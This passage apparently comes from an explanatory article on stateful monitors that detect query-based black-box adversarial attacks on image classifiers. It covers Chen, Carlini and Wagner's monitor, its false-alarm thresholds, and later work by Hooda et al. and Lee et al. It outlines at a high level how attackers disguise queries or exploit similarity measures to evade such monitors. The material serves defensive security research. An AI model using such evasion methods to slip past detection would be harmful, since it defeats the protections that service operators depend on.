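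Chen, Carlini and Wagner also tested attackers who knew about the monitor and disguised their queries. The versions of NES that disguised queries with simple image changes still caused at least a hundred detections on average. The monitor cannot detect a pure transfer attack, which sends no sequence of queries, so the researchers propose combining it with a network trained to resist transferred examples.

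They set the threshold so that the monitor would flag 0.1% of CIFAR-10's training images submitted in random order. At that rate, a customer who sent 1,000 unrelated pictures could expect one false alarm. The researchers concede that a real service may need a lower rate. Customers who submit many shots of the same scene, or successive frames of a video, would probably cause more false alarms.

A monitor of this kind would also undermine attacks designed to avoid flags. The modified OPT avoids about 4,300 flagged queries by sending more than a million accepted ones, many of them almost identical. Debenedetti and colleagues say their measure does not account for such monitors.

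Later work has found these monitors fallible. Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues (2023) show in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* that catching more attacks tends to mean more false alarms. Lee, Fang and Chang (2026) show in *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* that attackers can exploit weaknesses in how a monitor judges similarity, and they propose a monitor that also considers how the scores change from one query to the next. In tests with the Boundary Attack, HopSkipJump, SimBA and the Square Attack, its detection rate reached 100%, with false alarms on at most 6% of legitimate traffic.
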